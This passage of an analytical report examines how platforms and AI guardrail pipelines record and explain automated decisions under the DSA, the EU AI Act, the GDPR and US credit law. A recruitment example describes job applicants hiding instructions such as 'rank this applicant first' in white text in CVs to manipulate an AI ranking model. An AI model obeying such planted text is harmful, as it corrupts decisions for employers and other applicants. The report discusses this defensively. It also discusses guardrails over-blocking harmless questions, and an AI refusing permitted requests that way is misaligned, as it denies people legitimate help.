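To sample real entries, Brandes put the database's 396 platforms in random order and took one entry from each until there were 25. Twenty-three were dated 2 November 2026. The schema has a required field for why the content broke the rule, but in 18 entries no text gave a reason specific to the item. One of the better entries said that a browser extension had requested two named permissions it didn't use, while one of the worst had the word "VIDE", French for "empty", in the required field for the facts.

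The count of 18 depends on a judgment about how specific a reason must be. Some entries gave a short reason such as "Photo Quality Issue", which Brandes's written rule accepted. Under a stricter reading, which Brandes adopted partway through and reports separately, 24 of the 25 entries failed.

Brandes, the study's only author, also wrote the record format, the fictional records and the checks, and had seen the database's schema before writing the ten questions. A language model graded the 25 entries and Brandes checked its grades, but no independent person repeated the work. Brandes also did not test whether people can use a sufficient record better than an ordinary one. Anyone can easily confirm the gaps in the schema from its list of fields, but the percentages for real entries are much less certain because they come from only 25 of the more than 4.7 billion entries in the database.

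### Differences between platforms

*Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) analysed far more entries, but only their structured fields. It compared all 630 million statements that eight platforms submitted for the second half of 2025 with the summary reports that the same platforms must publish. The table covers five of the eight.

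| Platform | Statements | Per monthly EU user | Automation, according to the statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 184 million | 0.70 | No decisions fully automated |
| TikTok | 169 million | 0.95 | 91% fully automated |
| Pinterest | 169 million | 2.00 | 99% found without automation but decided partly by it |
| Instagram | 53 million | 0.18 | No decisions fully automated |
| X | 0.22 million | 0.003 | Almost no automation |

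These differences are weak evidence of how the platforms actually moderate content. In their summary reports, Facebook and Instagram describe extensive automated moderation, and Pinterest reports very high levels of fully automated decisions. X marked almost every decision as made without automation, which Trujillo and colleagues consider implausible because it typically acted on the day the content appeared. X also sends the database only decisions about illegal content. Its summary report lists 20.87 million actions taken on its own initiative to enforce its terms, none of which has a public entry.

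YouTube reported 29.95 million such actions against user content but submitted only 0.17 million matching statements. Trujillo and colleagues caution that different counting methods could explain some of these gaps, and that the data don't show which source is right. LinkedIn usually submitted statements on the day of the decision, while the median delay was 17.6 days at TikTok and 30.9 days at X.

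*The DSA Transparency Database* (2023) compared the same kinds of source for the database's first 100 days and already found that platforms followed its structure only in part. The Commission introduced common templates for the summary reports in July 2025 and adjusted the database to match, but the mismatches remained.

### Categories that hide the rule

The stated reasons are also often vague. *Automated Transparency* (Kaushal, van de Kerkhof et al., 2024) estimated that more than 99.8% of statements cite the platform's own terms instead of a law. These statements can still be informative, because a separate field gives the subject, such as violence or fraud. But one of the options in that field is "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions", which gives a reader almost no information.

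Ranucci and colleagues argue that the schema itself encourages platforms to choose this option. The category's optional keywords include nudity and age restrictions, which overlap with other categories, and any breach of a platform's terms fits it by definition. When they used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to sort the written policies of 31 services into the database's categories, the catch-all was the most common label, at 21.4% of the total. The experiment is weak support, since a human reader agreed with only about 30% of the labels in a sample, but the overlap is clear from the schema alone. Ranucci and colleagues recommend a compulsory field for the kind of rule involved, so that a seller's failure to verify their identity isn't classified as a harm.

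### Can two fields describe a chain of checks?

The European Commission's *API and Schema* gives platforms two structured fields for automation. One records whether automated means detected the content (yes or no). The other records whether the decision was fully, partially or not automated. *A Year of the DSA Transparency Database* (2025) and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) both swap the two sets of values, describing the detection field as having three possible values and the decision field as having two.

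A case from 2023 shows what the fields leave out. Meta's automated systems flagged a video of a speech in Pakistan's parliament 45 times as possible incitement to violence. Two human reviewers then disagreed about whether it broke the rules. Specialists decided it didn't, and the Oversight Board, an outside panel that reviews Meta's decisions, agreed. Because the video stayed up, Article 17 would not have required a statement even for a user in the EU. But suppose the specialists had decided to remove it.

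| Chain of checks | Automated detection | Automated decision |
|---|---|---|
| A classifier removes a post by itself | Yes | Fully |
| A classifier flags a post and one reviewer removes it | Yes | Partially or not |
| 45 flags, two reviewers who disagree, then specialists remove the video | Yes | Partially or not |
| A user reports a post, a classifier scores it and a reviewer removes it | No | Partially or not |

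The entries in the middle two rows could be identical, even though one post was a routine case and the other divided Meta's own staff. That disagreement is the answer to Brandes's second question, why the matter was unsettled, and it would be the most useful fact for someone writing a complaint. It is also unclear whether to choose "partially" or "not", because people made the final decision but might never have seen the video if software hadn't flagged it. Trujillo and colleagues want the Commission to define these terms.

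Together, the fields allow only six combinations, too few to record what happened at each of the bank's three stages. If each stage can block a request, let it through or not run, there are 27 possible combinations, before counting any scores, thresholds or versions.

The required field for facts and circumstances holds up to 5,000 characters, which is enough to describe the whole decision process. Meta could write, "Our software flagged this video 45 times. Two reviewers disagreed about it, and specialists then decided that it incites violence." The user would learn far more from this than from the two automation fields. Researchers would still struggle to compare such explanations across billions of entries, and the 25 entries that Brandes examined suggest that platforms rarely write them.

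A decision with several independent reasons is also hard to record. The main field for the ground accepts either "illegal" or "contrary to the terms", and an optional field can record that content contrary to the terms is also illegal. Among the eight platforms that Trujillo and colleagues studied, only Snapchat used this option systematically, in 28.9% of cases. LinkedIn and Pinterest report content that breaches both the law and their terms only as a breach of their terms. If their notices to users do the same, a user could persuade LinkedIn that a post is within its terms and then learn that LinkedIn also considers it illegal.

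### How often appeals succeed

The database has no field for whether a platform later reversed a decision, so nobody can use it to calculate reversal rates or check whether automated decisions are reversed more often on appeal. Platforms publish the outcomes of complaints only as totals in their summary reports. Of the eight platforms, only Pinterest reported any partial reversals, at 0.5% of its appeals.

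A reversal rate is easy to misread. Suppose a platform restricts a million posts, users appeal 20,000 of those restrictions, and the platform reverses 6,000. It has reversed 30% of the appealed restrictions but only 0.6% of all restrictions. Neither figure is the false-positive rate, since many people with a good case never appeal.

YouTube reported a precision of 0.8635 for automated moderation of user content, which means that about 14% of what its systems flagged didn't break the rules. If that rate applied to all 29.95 million actions in its report, about 4 million would have been mistakes that could go unchallenged. YouTube also reported that the same systems caught only 0.15% of the content that did break the rules, compared with 99.96% for advertisements, so it may be measuring something unusual.

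The cost of appealing also affects reversal rates. In a laboratory experiment in 2018 and 2019, Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec found that an outside dispute process made platforms' decisions more accurate. The process they tested had a binding outcome and charged users a fee, which was refunded if they won. The final act made the outcome non-binding and the fee optional. Users choose which dispute body hears their case, so the bodies compete, and none now charges users a fee.

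Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards the number of cases over their quality. They work with a partnership of online platforms, which pay for these disputes and would benefit from fewer of them, but the incentive they describe is real. If free appeals attract more weak cases, the reversal rate will fall even though the platforms' decisions are no better. A fee would raise the rate, partly by discouraging people with good cases who can't or won't pay.

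The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, identifies five problem areas: fees, which decisions the dispute settlement bodies may review, how platforms tell users about the bodies, whether platforms carry out the bodies' decisions, and how bodies and platforms exchange information about a case. The last of these matters most for a multi-stage pipeline. A body that receives only the post and the platform's rules can still judge whether the post should be restored. But without the results of each stage, it can't tell the platform which guardrail made the mistake, and the same guardrail may remove the user's next post.

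## The EU AI Act's rules on logs and explanations

The *Digital Services Act* requires companies to notify users about restrictions but doesn't require them to log what each guardrail did. The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, requires automatic logs for some AI systems and gives some people affected by those systems a right to an explanation. In July 2026, an amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, postponed most of the relevant duties (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026).

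The duties fall mainly on providers and deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and puts it on the market under its own name. A deployer uses the system in its work. The rules on logs and explanations cover only high-risk systems. A system can be high-risk because Annex III of the act lists its purpose, such as recruitment, education or credit assessment, or because it is part of a product covered by the safety laws in Annex I, such as a medical device. The act has no separate category for guardrails, so these rules apply to a guardrail only if it is part of a high-risk system or is one itself.

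### Who owes what to whom

The European Commission publishes the amended text of *Article 12*, *Article 26* and *Article 86*, and the law firm activeMind.legal reproduces *Article 19*. These four articles create the following duties for high-risk systems.

| Who | Duty | Owed to | Article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | Build the system so that it can log events automatically throughout its life | No individual, but authorities can check | 12 |
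| Provider | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No individual, but authorities can check | 19 |
| Deployer | Keep the logs it controls for at least six months | No individual, but authorities can check | 26(6) |
| Deployer | Monitor the system and report risks and serious incidents | Provider and authorities | 26(5) |
| Deployer | Disclose that it uses the system | People subject to its decisions and, if the deployer is an employer, affected workers and their representatives | 26(7), 26(11) |
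| Deployer | Explain a decision on request | The affected person | 86 |

None of these duties requires anyone to give the affected person the log. The person receives the deployer's explanation and would usually need an authority's help to compare it with the log.

Affected people may also ask for an explanation too late. Article 86 sets no deadline for requesting one or for answering the request. If an employer rejects an applicant on 10 January 2028 and the applicant asks why in August, the employer may already have deleted the log.

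Both retention duties cover only logs that the organisation controls. If an employer rents a recruitment system that runs on the provider's servers, the provider probably controls most of the logs. If the provider sends each application to an outside guardrail service, that service may hold the scores, although it is neither the provider nor the deployer of the recruitment system. Article 25(4) addresses this by requiring the supplier of a component to agree in writing to give the provider the information, technical access and help needed to comply. This duty doesn't apply to most free, open-source components. The 2026 amendment allows fines for breaching it.

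Deployers may not realise how much they are responsible for. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article the privacy association IAPP published before the amendment, describes a common misconception among deployers that record-keeping is "the vendor's job".

### What a log must record

*Article 12*, as published on artificialintelligenceact.eu, requires logs to cover events relevant to three purposes: finding situations in which the system might become risky or change substantially, helping the provider monitor the system after sale, and helping the deployer monitor its operation. It doesn't list the fields that most logs need.

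The Act sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd. Those logs must record when each use began and ended, which database the system searched, which input led to a match, and who verified the result.

For other systems, the provider has to work out which guardrail events matter. A sudden rise in blocks would help a deployer monitor the system. A single mistaken block might not seem relevant to any of the three purposes, although a complainant would want to investigate it. Article 12 also doesn't mention stages that did not run, so a log like the invented bank's original one, which omitted the rule on unverified customers, might comply.

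### The new dates

| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | All of the act that has no other date, including the duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban on AI systems that generate sexual images of real people without consent, or child sexual abuse material |
| 2 December 2027 | Articles 12, 19 and 26 for systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | The same articles for systems in products under Annex I |

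EU lawmakers postponed the high-risk duties, which were due to start in August 2026 for Annex III systems, because technical standards and national authorities weren't ready. The Commission had proposed waiting until it could confirm that the standards were available. Parliament and the Council preferred fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The logging duties will therefore start in December 2027 even if the logging standards are unfinished.

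Many existing systems will remain exempt after that. Under Article 111(2), the act applies to operators of a high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date only if its design changes significantly afterwards. If one unit is sold before that date, later units of the same type and model are also exempt. A recruitment product that goes on sale in November 2027 could therefore stay on the market for years without the required logs. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if the design has not changed.

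This exemption is hard to apply to guardrails because companies change them so often. Article 111(2) refers to "significant changes" in design, while the amendment's introductory text says the exemption lasts as long as the design "remains unchanged". Neither text makes clear whether retraining a classifier counts as a change in design. If it does, a provider that retrains a classifier to fix a faulty guardrail would take on all the high-risk duties, so it has a reason to leave the fault alone. If it doesn't, a pipeline could remain exempt even after retraining makes its verdicts very different.

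### Whether Article 86 already applies

The amended *Article 113*, which the compliance company Holistic AI reproduces, sets 2 August 2026 as the starting date for the whole act, with exceptions. The 2027 and 2028 dates apply only to Sections 1, 2 and 3 of Chapter III, which include Articles 12, 19 and 26. No exception covers Section 4 of Chapter IX, which contains Article 86, so the amendment did not postpone that article. *Article 86* on artificialintelligenceact.eu also gives 2 August 2026 as the starting date, although the site has moved Article 12 to December 2027.

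It is much less clear that anyone can use the right yet. Article 86 covers decisions based on "a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III", but Article 6, which makes those systems high-risk, doesn't apply until December 2027 because it is in Section 1 of Chapter III.

An affected person could argue that Annex III already identifies the systems, and that lawmakers could have added Article 86 to the exceptions if they had wanted to delay it. Their reasons for the delay also concerned the duties in Chapter III. A deployer could reply that "high-risk" must mean more than "listed in Annex III", because Article 6 excludes some listed systems that pose no significant risk. Until Article 6 applies, nobody can say with legal certainty which systems it excludes.

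Article 111(2) gives the deployer a stronger argument. Any Annex III system in use today was on the market before December 2027. Read literally, the provision applies the act to that system's operators, including deployers, only if its design changes significantly from that date onwards, which can't have happened yet. On this reading, Article 86 is in force but binds nobody for its first 16 months. A court might reject that result because it would make the starting date pointless, or because the amendment's introductory text presents the exemption mainly as relief for sellers. But the deployer would probably have a respectable argument for refusing a request for an explanation made before December 2027.

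Until the act's logging rules apply, it doesn't require deployers to keep logs or providers to build systems that produce them, so even a willing deployer might have little to base an explanation on. Enforcement is also incomplete. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* reports that only a few countries, including Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania, had notified the Commission of their national contact points.

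### What Article 86 requires

Once people can use the right, the deployer must give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in the decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies even if a person made the final decision, as long as they based it on the system's output. The decision must have legal effects or affect someone to a similar degree, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right covers only Annex III systems, except those for critical infrastructure, so a patient refused by a guardrail in a medical device would need another legal basis for an explanation, even though the device must keep logs.

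Article 86 also does not apply where another EU law already provides the same right, as data protection law sometimes does. An analysis from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, argues that this overlap and the restriction to high-risk systems may limit the right's practical effect.

The Act's wording on explanations leaves a lot open. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that an explanation should cover the system's purpose, the personal data and other inputs it used, and how these led to the outcome. BEUC wants the explanation to help people recognise a breach of their rights, such as a lack of effective human oversight, and complain to an authority. It has asked the EU for guidelines that would also encourage deployers to explain decisions without waiting for a request.

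BEUC's list would help someone contest a decision more than it would help them get a different result next time. Article 86 doesn't expressly require a counterfactual explanation or a complete list of reasons. The public-housing family whose application failed on both assets and home ownership could receive a clear explanation of the asset limit alone. Whether that would satisfy Article 86 depends on whether home ownership is a "main element" of the decision. It should be, since the family can't succeed without dealing with it, but the act doesn't define the term.

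### Two logging standards

Two technical standards are meant to make Article 12 more concrete. ISO/IEC 24970 is an international standard for logging in AI systems, and prEN 18229-1 is a European draft that refers to it. *EU AI Act* (2025), from the German engineering association VDE, summarises the drafts as they stood in December 2025.

| | ISO/IEC 24970 |
|---|---|
| Triggers | Routine operation, automated monitoring such as safety checks, and human interventions |
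| Information to log | Error codes, severity and context; failed operations, retries, fallbacks, escalation and notices to users; times, components and, where privacy permits, users |
| Storage | Long-term storage only where law or regulation requires it, with secure backups |
| Access | Rules on who may read, write or delete logs; outsiders need permission and must protect the logs and delete them when no longer needed |
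| Information model | A sample data structure in an annex, which companies can adapt |

Much of this suits guardrails. A record of components could identify the stage that blocked a request, and a record of fallbacks and notices would show what the user received. But VDE's summary of the required information concentrates on errors, and a guardrail that blocks a harmless question may be working as its developers intended. The summary doesn't mention thresholds, combination rules or checks that a request passed. An auditor would need these to reconstruct a verdict, and a company could add them to its logs.

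The European draft connects this technical material to the AI Act. It covers how to use risk management to choose which events to log, which events help providers and deployers monitor a system, what the instructions for use must contain, and the special rules for biometric identification. It distinguishes changes inside a system, such as a drop in performance, from changes outside it, such as a new group of users.

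Smith (2026) explains in *Two standards, one architecture* that this division follows a 1991 agreement between the international and European standards bodies to avoid duplicating work. The European standard will include a table that links its clauses to the act's requirements. After the EU publishes a reference to the finished standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows it will have a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities will presume it has met the matching requirements unless there is evidence to the contrary.

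Neither standard has reached that point. ISO's members voted on an earlier draft of ISO/IEC 24970 (2025) between November 2025 and February 2026, and Smith reports that it had become a final draft by June. *Artificial intelligence*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, now lists it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests publication this year, but still lists the European version as a final draft. StandICT.eu's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* lists the international text as a final draft too. The other standard, EN 18229-1, is further behind. The British standards body issued the draft for public comment in May as *BS EN 18229-1 AI trustworthiness framework* (BSI, 2026) and lists no later stage.

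### Arguments over an open format

Neither the act nor ISO/IEC 24970 sets a schema for logs. The main argument for not setting one is that high-risk systems have little in common. A tool that ranks job applicants and one that controls a medical device produce different events, and a single schema would either omit important ones or fill every log with empty fields. An open format also lets companies keep their existing logging software and avoid storing personal data that serves no purpose. It can accommodate new techniques, whereas a schema written for single classifiers would have no field for the blended score in Anthropic's cascade.

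The EU made a similar choice in the 2026 amendment, which replaced the Commission's power to impose a template for monitoring plans with guidance and a voluntary template. The EU's stated reason was flexibility for providers.

The argument against this freedom is that companies can use it to record very little. The appliedAI Institute's *Record-keeping* notes that the act gives no specific guidance on which data to record. Two providers could both comply and still produce logs that nobody can compare. An authority investigating ten recruitment systems would have to learn ten formats, and if three suppliers contributed to a verdict, they might produce three logs with no shared identifier.

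A fixed schema doesn't solve this by itself, as the vague entries in the EU's database of content restrictions show. The rule for biometric identification is a better model because it specifies what a log must contain but not its format. A similar minimum for guardrails could require each stage's version and result (including "did not run"), any threshold, and the rule for combining results. Companies could store this information however they liked, and an auditor could still reconstruct most verdicts.

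### A guardrail inside a recruitment system

Suppose a company buys a system that ranks job applications. Some applicants hide instructions in their CVs, such as "rank this applicant first" in white text, so the provider added a classifier that sets suspicious applications aside. A security engineer's CV describes this trick as part of their work. The classifier scores the CV 0.92, above its threshold of 0.80, so the ranking model never receives it. A recruiter interviews people from the ranked list and rejects everyone else, including the engineer.

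If the provider first sells this system after 2 December 2027, all the duties in the table above apply. The system must be able to log relevant events, and the provider and employer must keep whatever logs they control. The employer must tell the engineer that it uses a high-risk system to help make decisions about them. The separate duty to inform workers and their representatives doesn't clearly cover an applicant who doesn't yet work there.

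The employer must also assign human oversight to people with the necessary competence and authority. A recruiter who receives only the ranked list can't oversee the applications missing from it, so the employer would need someone to review those too.

Under Article 86, the engineer could ask why the company rejected them. A good answer would be, "A security check mistook a passage in your CV for hidden instructions. Our ranking software did not assess your application, and no recruiter read it." This explains the system's role and the main element of the decision without revealing the score or threshold. It also shows the engineer what to contest, though Article 86 doesn't require the employer to reconsider. Answering "We chose candidates whose experience was a closer match" would be false, since nobody compared the engineer's experience with anyone else's.

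The answer could change if the employer had installed the classifier itself, for instance on the mail server that receives applications. The employer might then argue that the classifier is a general security tool outside the high-risk system, and that the rejection wasn't based on the ranking model's output because there was none. The engineer could reply that software that removes job applications is filtering candidates, whatever its official purpose. If the employer's argument succeeded, neither the logging duties nor Article 86 would cover the check that decided the outcome. Two applicants rejected because of the same classifier could therefore have different rights, depending on who installed it and where.

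### A blocked question to a general chatbot

Suppose a biology student asks a general chatbot how a toxin affects nerve cells, and a guardrail blocks the question. Articles 12, 19, 26 and 86 don't apply, because Annex III lists systems by purpose and answering questions from the public isn't on the list.

The company does have to tell the student that they are dealing with an AI system. This duty took effect on 2 August 2026, as *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) and Kowalski (2026), a lawyer at DAC Beachcroft, explain. The duty doesn't require the company to disclose that a guardrail acted, or why.

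| | Job application set aside | Chatbot question blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic logs, kept for six months | Required from December 2027 for new or redesigned systems | Not required |
| Notice that an AI system is in use | Required from December 2027 | Required since August 2026 |
| Explanation on request | Article 86, probably usable from December 2027 | None |
| Complaint to an authority | Possible if the applicant suspects a breach of the act | Possible on the same terms, but the refusal itself breaches nothing |

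According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded*, any person or company with grounds to believe that someone has infringed the act can complain to a market surveillance authority, which enforces it. The student could complain if the chatbot had posed as a human, but not just because it refused to answer.

A regulator could learn more than the student. If the same company or group makes both a general-purpose model and the chatbot built on it, the Commission's AI Office normally supervises the chatbot. Under Regulation 2026/1744, the office can order the company to give it access to the system, explain how the system works and retain data needed to assess compliance. It can also appoint outside auditors. These powers are for investigating whether the company follows the act, not for handling individual complaints. A retention order also can't recover logs the company has already deleted.

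The act also gives companies a reason to block more. From 2 December 2026, it bans generating sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban covers providers whose systems can foreseeably produce such images and lack reasonable safeguards. The amendment lists "runtime prompt guardrails" as one example of these safeguards, and a provider risks a penalty if its guardrails miss too much. A cautious guardrail might therefore block a nurse who asks for an anatomical drawing of nobody in particular, even though the ban doesn't cover it. The act gives the nurse no right to an explanation of the refusal.

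One reason to leave this gap is that most refusals do the user little harm, since they can rephrase the question or ask elsewhere. Another is that individual explanations for thousands of refusals a day would help people evade the guardrails. But Article 86 wouldn't cover the student even if the refusal did serious harm, because a system's effects matter only if its purpose is on the list. The rules on statements of reasons don't clearly fill the gap either.

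The same chatbot can come under the high-risk rules if someone uses it differently. If an employer adapts it to rank job applicants, the employer may become the provider of a high-risk system and have to ensure that the system keeps logs. The chatbot's maker would normally have to provide documents and technical access, but is exempt if it has clearly ruled out such uses. In that case, the employer could be responsible for logging a guardrail that it can't inspect.

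The invented bank's customer is in the same position as the student, because a question about where to invest isn't an application for credit. If the bank had used AI to assess the customer for a loan, Annex III would cover the system.

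## Credit scores that pass through several companies

If an automated system refused the invented bank's customer a loan, the customer could ask for an explanation before the AI Act's new rules apply. EU data protection law and US lending law already require companies to explain such refusals.

A loan application may go through a credit bureau's score, another firm's fraud filter and the lender's own rules, and any of them can lead to a refusal. AI guardrail pipelines have a similar structure, although they check what enters or leaves a model rather than a person's finances. Credit decisions therefore illustrate who owes an explanation when the stages belong to different companies.

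### When a score is already a decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts purely automated decisions that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. A company may make such a decision only if it is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles the person to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

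These rights are hard to use when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. SCHUFA, a private German company, sells scores that predict behaviour such as whether someone will repay a loan. It places each person in a group with similar characteristics and assumes they will behave as the group has. After SCHUFA sent a lender negative information about a woman known in court papers as OQ, the lender refused her a loan. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her and told it to erase some she considered wrong.

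SCHUFA sent OQ her score and a broad outline of its methods. It refused to list the factors or their weights, citing trade secrecy, and added that it only supplied information and that its clients made the decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner for the state of Hesse. After the commissioner rejected her complaint, she went to court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the EU's Court of Justice whether the score was itself an automated decision.

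According to Verfassungsblog's *To Score Is to Decide* (2023), this was the Court's first opportunity to interpret Article 22. In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, the judges applied three conditions:

- There must be a decision. The judges held that this term is broad enough to include a calculated probability.
- The decision must be purely automated. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA's scoring was.
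- The effects must be legal or similarly significant. The Wiesbaden court had found that when a consumer's score is too low, the bank refuses the loan in almost all cases.

The score therefore counted as a decision, because it played a "determining role" in whether the bank granted credit.

The judges also reasoned that if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would owe no explanation, and the lender couldn't give one because it generally doesn't have the details of the score. Boardman concludes in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that the duties in Article 22 fall on the credit bureau, not just the lender.

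A score that lenders rely on this heavily is unlawful unless one of the three exceptions applies. The Wiesbaden court seriously doubted that German law provided one, because that law regulates how companies use scores but not how they calculate them.

Under the ruling, whether a credit score counts as a decision depends on how much the lender relies on it. If one lender refuses everyone below a minimum score and another treats the score as one of twenty considerations, the same score may be a decision for the first lender's applicants but not for the second's. The bureau's duties would then depend on its clients' internal rules, which it may not know.

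### What counts as an explanation

A second case concerned the content of the explanation. An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a woman known as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her not creditworthy. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". It also sent her a score that suggested her credit was very good.

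In October 2019 an Austrian court ruled that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough about CK's credit score. The company sent nothing more, but the City of Vienna, which had to enforce the ruling, decided that the company had complied. CK went back to court, and the Vienna judges appointed an expert to work out what the company should disclose. The expert listed CK's data, the mathematical formula, the value assigned to her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted the company to list the scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check the information she received.

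The Vienna court then asked the Court of Justice of the European Union what the GDPR requires. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice held that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The explanation must be concise and easy to understand, and the person must be able to tell which of their data the company used. Where the Article 15 right applies, it may displace the similar one in Article 86 of the AI Act.

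| What the company offers | Is it enough? |
|---|---|
| A complex formula or algorithm, with nothing else | No |
| A detailed description of every step | No |
| No explanation, because the system is too complex | No |
| How far different personal data would have changed the result | A national court could find that it is |

The last row describes a counterfactual explanation. Companies can't assume that one will always satisfy the law, because the judges were discussing profiling like CK's and left the Vienna court to decide whether a counterfactual would be enough in her case.

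The second row matters most for a pipeline with many stages. The log record proposed for the bank's assistant, with its scores, thresholds and versions, would help an auditor. Under this judgment, however, sending it to the customer would not count as an explanation.

Because the explanation must cover what the company "actually applied", a company can't satisfy Article 15 by describing how its system is supposed to work. If the Vienna court confirms that CK's real assessment differed from the favourable score she received, Dun & Bradstreet must explain how it reached the real one.

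### How the Court weighs trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet argued that trade secrecy protected any further details. Austrian law supported this, because it generally denied people access to their data if access would compromise a business or trade secret.

The Court of Justice ruled that a country can't have a general rule that denies people an explanation whenever it would reveal a trade secret. A company that believes an explanation would do so must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The same applies to other people's data, such as the list of scores that the expert wanted. The company shouldn't refuse all information because some of it is secret.

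This arrangement lets someone independent check a claim that the affected person can't. The Vienna court pointed out that without it, a company could give false information and nobody would know. But the check starts only after somebody complains, and it can take so long that few people would go through it for a phone contract. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the Court's judgment. CK also waited more than five years for the Court's judgment after winning an Austrian ruling, and her case then had to return to Vienna.

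### Proposed changes to Article 22

The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, in a package called the Digital Omnibus. This proposal is separate from the law that postponed parts of the AI Act. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, objected that the Commission wanted to abandon the general ban on purely automated decisions. In its March *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed signs that the Council, which represents the member states' governments, had dropped the restructuring of the article.

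A later draft, the Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus* (2026), contained a narrower change. Its introductory text would stop rejected applicants from arguing, as they currently can, that an automated decision wasn't "necessary" for a contract because an employee could have made it. The draft would also let companies refuse a request for access to personal data if they can show that the requester had an abusive intention, for example because the requester offered to withdraw the request in return for some benefit.

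None of this is law yet. The Council agreed its negotiating position on 21 October 2026. White reported the next day, in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*, that talks could begin only after the European Parliament had agreed its own position. In mid-November, *Digitaler Omnibus*, a page on the German news site netzpolitik.org, still described the GDPR changes as planned.

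### The US duty to give specific reasons

US law focuses on the lender. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, gives a lender 30 days after receiving a complete application to notify the applicant of its decision. If the lender refuses credit, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's text of the regulation, citing "internal standards" or a failure to reach the required score isn't enough.

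The CFPB's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons for lenders to give but advises that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender actually considered. However, the lender needn't explain how a factor counted against the applicant, so a notice can list "length of residence" without adding that it was too short.

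For scoring systems, the commentary describes two acceptable ways to select the reasons. The lender can choose the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below people who only just passed, or those on which the applicant scored furthest below all applicants. These methods can produce different lists. In the made-up example below, the pass mark is 130 points, the applicant has 83, and the lender gives two reasons.

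| Factor | Applicant's points | Average of those who just passed | Gap | Average of all applicants | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment history | 48 | 60 | 12 | 78 | 30 |
| Existing debts | 20 | 45 | 25 | 48 | 28 |
| Length of credit history | 15 | 30 | 15 | 35 | 20 |

The first method selects existing debts and length of credit history, while the second selects payment history and existing debts. Both lists are accurate, but neither shows how much the applicant would have to improve. If the applicant raised both factors on the first list to the average for applicants who just passed, they would have 48 + 45 + 30 = 123 points, and the lender would refuse them again.

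The commentary also covers decisions with two stages, a score and a person's assessment. The reasons given for a refusal must come from the stage the applicant failed. If the score falls in a grey area and a person then refuses the application, the reasons must come from both stages. If a single fact such as a bankruptcy triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. Most guardrail notices are less precise and don't identify the stage that blocked a request.

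### Which CFPB circulars still apply

The CFPB's list *Withdrawn Guidance* shows that on 12 May 2025 the bureau withdrew two circulars that gave separate guidance on lenders that use AI. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) dealt with lenders that use complex algorithms, including AI, in any part of their credit decisions. Circular 2023-03 covered the bureau's sample forms for refusal notices.

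America's Credit Unions' *Withdrawn! Sixty-Seven Pieces of Guidance Withdrawn by the CFPB* quotes the bureau as saying the withdrawals are "not necessarily final", but for now the bureau has decided not to enforce or rely on the circulars.

Regulation B and its commentary remain in force, and neither exempts complex algorithms, so a lender that can't identify the factors behind a refusal can't write a compliant notice. But the withdrawal removes a document that applicants could cite if a lender blamed the complexity of its model. In the EU, the Court of Justice has explicitly ruled out complexity as an excuse.

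### One application, three companies

Suppose a customer of the invented bank applies for a loan. The bank runs three checks and automatically refuses the application if the customer fails any of them. The customer fails all three.

| Check | Result | What the outside company knows | What the bank knows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit bureau's score | 580, when the bank requires 620 | The credit file, the factors and their weights | The score, its main factors and the minimum |
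| Fraud filter | "High risk" | The customer's phone number appeared on an earlier fraudulent application | The label "high risk" |
| Bank's own rule | Loan repayments would take 46% of income, when the limit is 40% | Nothing | Income, repayments and the limit |

The phone company reassigned the number, so the fraud warning is a mistake. The customer asks, "What would have to change for me to get this loan?"

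The credit bureau could calculate that paying off a credit card would raise the customer's score to 625, but it doesn't know that the bank requires 620. The bank knows the minimum but can't predict how much paying off the card would raise the score. The fraud company could correct its record of the customer's phone number, but the customer may not know that the company exists. Even if each company answered truthfully about its own check, none could tell the customer what it would take to be approved.

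The law requires each of them to disclose something.

| Company | In the EU | In the US |
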